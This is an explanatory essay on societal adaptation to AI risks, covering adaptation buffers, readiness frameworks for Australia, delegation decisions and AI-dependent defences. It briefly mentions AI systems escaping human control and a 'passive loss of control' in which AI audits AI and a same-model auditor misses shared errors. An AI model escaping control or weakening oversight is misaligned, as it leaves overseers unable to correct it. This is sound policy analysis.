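The three kinds of measure multiply one another's effects:

lasting harm = number of attempts × share that mislead voters × share that nobody puts right.

Suppose that 100 groups try to mislead voters, half of them succeed and nobody corrects the results, leaving 50 lasting harms. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the share that succeed and remedy halves the share of harms that last, the total falls to about six. Three mediocre measures can therefore do as much as a single measure that prevents about 88% of the harm. The real gain would probably be smaller, because penalties mostly deter careless groups, and those that remain are likely to be better at avoiding detection.

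Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that any of these measures works. Recent elections suggest that some work poorly, since chatbots often accepted fakes as genuine and Romania took more than five months to replace its annulled election. The framework is more useful for finding gaps. For example, a country that has spent its whole budget on detection tools can use it to see that it has no plan for when they fail.

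### A cycle of three steps

A list of measures soon goes out of date, so Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle that a society would have to keep repeating. The society identifies and assesses a risk, finds and compares possible responses, then puts the best ones into practice and measures whether they work.

Societies can sometimes adapt quickly, at least in part. After the fake Biden call of January 2024, American regulators banned AI voices in such calls in less than three weeks, because a law on automated calls already gave them the power. Covering AI in campaign advertising generally would require a new law, which Congress still hasn't passed. An institution can therefore adapt much faster if someone already has broad authority to act, although broad authority is also easier to abuse.

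The first step is often harder with AI than with older dangers. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's part in a harm can be indirect and mixed with many other causes, whereas smoking causes harm in simpler, better understood ways. Even so, governments took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely known. A fall in national reading scores could have half a dozen causes, and a ministry that waits to separate them may lose years before it starts the second step.

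Later steps can fail for other reasons. The people who understand a risk may lack the power to act on it, an agency may lack money or technical staff, and some responses need several countries to cooperate. Delay matters most when one harm leads to others that are harder to deal with. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of job losses that lead to mass discontent and instability.

### Measuring readiness

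A government could assess how well prepared it is with the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues adapted from methods for assessing readiness for natural disasters. The framework sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on online services. Coping capacity covers the means of responding immediately after a shock, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the danger over the longer term, such as training more security specialists.

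Gandhi and colleagues tried it on Australia for two dangers, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Some of the results conflicted. An international index put Australia in its top group for cybersecurity, yet only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. About 30 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees reported cyber incidents, compared with an average of just under 20 per cent across the OECD. Australian firms may suffer more attacks, or they may be better at noticing them.

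Several important figures were old or missing. Many of the health scores came from an index published in 2021. No cybersecurity index gave usable detail on its components, so the number of developers with accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub was used as a proxy for the number of security professionals. The table also includes a B− that Claude gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological emergencies.

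The biggest gap was the lack of a baseline. Gandhi and colleagues had not defined what an adequately prepared country would look like or collected the same data for other countries, so they could identify Australia's weak spots but couldn't say whether it was ready. They were right not to give it an overall score, because averages can mislead here. A country that scores 90 for vulnerability (where a high score means few weaknesses), 85 for adaptive capacity and 5 for coping capacity has the same average as one that scores 60 on all three, but the first could hardly respond to an attack.

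The framework does not yet cover elections, schools or courts. Measures for schools would be fairly easy to define. Vulnerability could be the share of a final grade that comes from unsupervised work, coping capacity could be the number of days an exam board needs to set a replacement paper, and adaptive capacity could be how long the last change to assessment rules took. Most education ministries could collect these figures within a year, but showing that the figures predict how well schools withstand AI would take much longer.

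### How fast AI spreads

Institutions need less preparation if AI spreads slowly enough for them to adjust as it arrives. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. An invention changes the economy only after firms have built products around it, reorganised their work and satisfied regulators, and each step takes time however capable the invention is. They cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

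The finding dates from 2024, and AI use has grown since. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, but adoption is very uneven. More than half the population uses it in some countries, while probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. It especially disputes the idea that safety concerns will delay AI use for decades. The court cases support this objection, since even lawyers, who risk fines and suspension, have filed chatbot-written documents without reading them.

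Both sides are probably right about different users. A hospital or ministry has to buy a system, test it and retrain its staff before AI changes how it works, while a pupil needs only a phone. In the Chinese county, about 80 per cent of secondary pupils used AI within two and a half years of ChatGPT's release, and applications per job on Freelancer.com more than doubled in less than two years. Because institutions adopt AI slowly, they have time to decide how to use it themselves, but they have little time to prepare for how pupils, applicants and campaigners will use it.

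Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this about deliberate attacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they write that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their confidence about attacks comes from a separate argument, that society can strengthen its defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan support this view with the history of computer security. Programs that search for software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years. Defenders used the same programs, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and security improved even though no one restricted who could own a computer. The transition was rough, though, and for a time teenagers could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause similar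 trouble for poorly defended institutions such as schools, hospitals and small government agencies.

Road safety also shows that societies can adapt to a dangerous technology, but slowly. According to AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, road deaths began to fall around 1970 because of seatbelts, safer cars, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. But cars had been spreading for more than half a century by then, and the improvements came too late for the people who had already died.

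### The adaptation buffer

When a danger first appears in the most advanced models, institutions can estimate how long they have to adapt from how quickly the cost of matching those models falls. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, observes that the best models keep getting more expensive to build, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability drops quickly. Something that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a good gaming computer in a couple of years. A government that tried to keep an ability away from criminals for ever would therefore have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

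Toner proposes using the interval instead. She calls it an "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Whether a response arrives in time depends on

time to spare = advance warning + lag before wide availability − time the response takes.

Researchers can sometimes see a capability coming before any model has it, and this warning gives institutions more time to adapt. The table starts with four months, the low end of Breeden's estimate of how far open models lag behind, then adds six months that could come from earlier warning or from delaying the release of open models.

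| Response | Time it takes | With a 4-month buffer | With a 10-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fix | 2 weeks | 3½ months early | 9½ months early |
| Quick change to an agency's rules | 6 months | 2 months late | 4 months early |
| New law or curriculum | 2 years | 20 months late | 14 months late |

A late response can still be useful. American federal elections come every two years, so if a new electoral rule arrives two months late and the timing is random, there is about a one in twelve chance that an election falls in the unprotected period. If the rule arrives 20 months late, the chance is five in six. A short delay does little damage when people can repair the harm, as with a month of unreliable exam marks, but even one unprotected month may be too long when they can't.

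Toner was writing about misuse such as hacking and biological weapons, which companies try to block in their own products. The buffer is much shorter for harms from permitted uses, because anyone who pays for an assistant can use a leading model to write an essay, a job application or a letter to a regulator on the day the model goes on sale. Schools and employers therefore have no buffer and have to rely on advance warning.

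A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. The letters that GPT-3 wrote to state legislators in 2020 were a warning, more than two years before ChatGPT. But in 2026, campaigners were still asking who had really sent the comments to Southern California's air regulator.

Toner herself doubts that the buffer will always be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several new dangers could also arrive at once, along with economic and political turmoil, and she doubts society would cope with that. She does not apply her argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

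### Slowing AI down to gain time

If institutions cannot reform faster, governments could try to slow the spread of AI. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in a 2026 essay that AI's risks are so unpredictable, even to its developers, that they justify extraordinary measures, including banning companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions of this kind rely on a single barrier. They think the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones, so a government that wanted to preserve that gap would have to license models, restrict the release of open models and eventually control what researchers can publish. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train a model, the barrier would fail, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. They recall that the US government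 tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Court rulings and executive action later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The weakest part of their case is that strengthening defences requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and local governments to act together, and by their own account the American federal government is poor at this. Restricting a few companies is simpler, and the president can sometimes do it alone. If normal policymaking is as slow as they say, the alternative to an imperfect restriction may be very little protection for several years.

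The two camps disagree less in practice than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and Toner supports keeping the newest capabilities private for a while before open versions appear. She has also found that many people who call for tight control of AI, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release new systems in stages, also to allow time to prepare.

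Delaying advanced AI by months would help some institutions a great deal and others hardly at all. With the six extra months in the table, an agency could change its rules early instead of late, but a law that takes two years would still arrive more than a year late. Even a two-year delay would be wasted if legislators didn't begin until the end of it. A delay also postpones benefits, such as a chatbot that helps a tenant answer an eviction notice. The case for slowing AI down is therefore strongest where an institution has a specific reform under way and can say how long it needs.

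### When repairing the damage later is the wrong plan

Adapting afterwards assumes that there will be something left to adapt. Suppose that a ministry is thinking of handing its decisions on welfare payments to an AI system. Doing so now brings a gain of 4 this year. Later, the system turns out to be good with probability 0.7, which brings another 10, or bad with probability 0.3, which costs 20. If the ministry can take the work back as soon as it discovers that the system is bad, it avoids the later loss, and delegating now is worth

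4 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 11.

If it can't take the work back, perhaps because the staff who knew how to do it have gone, delegating is worth

4 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 5.

The ministry could instead wait a year to learn whether the system is good. It would give up the first gain of 4 but then delegate only if the system is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. It should therefore delegate now if it can reverse the decision and wait if it can't. If the decision can't be reversed, an official who compared delegation's average value of 5 only with doing nothing would wrongly delegate now.

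An irreversible choice has a hidden drawback, because it gives up the chance to use whatever people learn later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this idea in a 1974 paper on whether to develop natural areas, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

Most real decisions fall between the two cases. If q is the probability that the ministry could take the work back, delegating now is worth 5 + 6q, which is more than waiting is worth when q is above one third. Keeping a few experienced officials and letting them handle some cases by hand could easily raise q above that threshold, and would usually cost far less than the loss it guards against.

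Waiting is also worth less if nobody learns anything in the meantime. If every ministry waits for the others to go first, they will know no more next year than they do now, and the irreversible step will be worth only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A ministry can avoid this by running a trial. Suppose it delegates a tenth of its cases and can never take that tenth back. It gains 0.4 this year, then has a 0.7 chance of going on to the full gain of 10 and a 0.3 chance of being stuck with a loss of 2. The total is 6.8, almost as much as waiting is worth when others provide the information, and the trial produces that information without relying on them.

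The same reasoning applies to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, since a law that is hard to repeal is also an irreversible choice. Legislators can keep their options open by making new rules lapse unless renewed. Supervised exams are easy to introduce early because a school can return to coursework the following year.

### What experts expect

*Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports answers from 386 experts. Of these, 82 per cent expected AI to have a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. Asked how resilient people would be to that level of change, 45 per cent answered "a little" or "not at all", while about half thought people would be somewhat to very resilient.

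These figures describe only the people who replied, who are not a random sample of experts. The question was also about people in general, and a court system could cope badly even if most people cope well. More than 200 of the experts also wrote essays, which deal more directly with institutions. Many argue that society has relied too heavily on individual toughness and should build protection into its institutions instead. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, writes that individuals can't be expected to find errors in complex systems alone, so they need courts, regulators and ombudsmen who will treat an automated decision as something to challenge. The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer is much more hopeful and expects people to meet this challenge as they have met earlier ones.

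Rotenberg's point fits the cases of invented court citations, which opponents and judges caught far more reliably than the people who had filed them. But the experts' proposals are more useful as a list of worries than as a plan, because they range from international treaties to citizens' assemblies and homes without smart devices, without ranking them or saying what they would cost.

### Who pays for adaptation

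The cost of adapting often falls on people who did not choose the change. When a company earns money from an assistant that can write essays, universities pay for the extra exams. A large university can probably afford them, but a small pollster that has to start recruiting people by post, or a school district that needs better computer security, may not have the money.

Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions are popular partly because they place most of the burden on the companies that create the risk. Strengthening society's defences places no such burden on AI companies, so others have to fund it. Kapoor and Narayanan call the companies' own security programmes, such as OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, important but insufficient.

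A tax on AI companies could cover some of the cost and would be fairer than leaving it to schools and local governments, but it would be harder to collect from foreign developers or those that give their models away. General taxation avoids this problem and makes sense for protections that would be worth having even without AI, such as backups of hospital records. Governments may still see such spending as a distraction from the race to build better AI, but Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national strategy.

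Climate policy offers a rough comparison. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance is spent on adapting to a warmer climate, with most of the rest spent on limiting the warming. The right share for adapting to AI could be higher or lower, but a government can't judge whether its own share is right unless it records what it spends on adaptation.

### Defences that depend on AI

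Many proposed defences themselves use AI. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies to provide AI systems for defence, and defenders could have a head start of a few months before open models catch up.

Such defences risk creating a new dependence on AI. Bernardi and colleagues describe a scenario in which officials let AI make decisions because it is efficient, the decisions become too numerous and complex for people to check, and the officials then use AI to audit them. Bengio and colleagues call it "passive loss of control" when widespread reliance on AI undermines human control without anyone intending it.

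An AI auditor is also a weaker check if it resembles the system it audits. Suppose a system gets 10 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and an independent auditor catches 90 per cent of the errors, missing one. If the auditor instead runs on the same underlying model, it might miss five of the errors because it shares the flaws that caused them. If it catches 90 per cent of the other five, between five and six errors get through on average. Tests on known mistakes might not reveal this weakness unless they include errors that both systems miss.

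Dependence on a supplier can also cause trouble without an error or an attack. In 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for eight days, and Gandhi and colleagues note that this disrupted public health messages during the pandemic. A foreign supplier of AI defences could withdraw its service because of a legal dispute, a change of owner or an order from its own government.

Institutions would be unwise to refuse to use AI for defence, because attackers will use it anyway and people cannot check millions of lines of code by hand. Relying on AI is less dangerous when people can still do the essential part of the work without it, even if more slowly. A court whose citation checker fails can ask a clerk to look up the cases, but a hospital whose AI security system fails may have nobody who can tell which machines are safe to switch back on.

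Institutions can find out whether they can still do their work without an AI system by turning it off for a day. Greg Sherwin, one of the experts in the Elon University canvass, points to "chaos engineering", in which Amazon's cloud business deliberately gives its teams and machines difficult problems to find weaknesses. A tax office could run a similar test once a year by processing a day's returns without AI, then hire or retrain people if it couldn't finish them.
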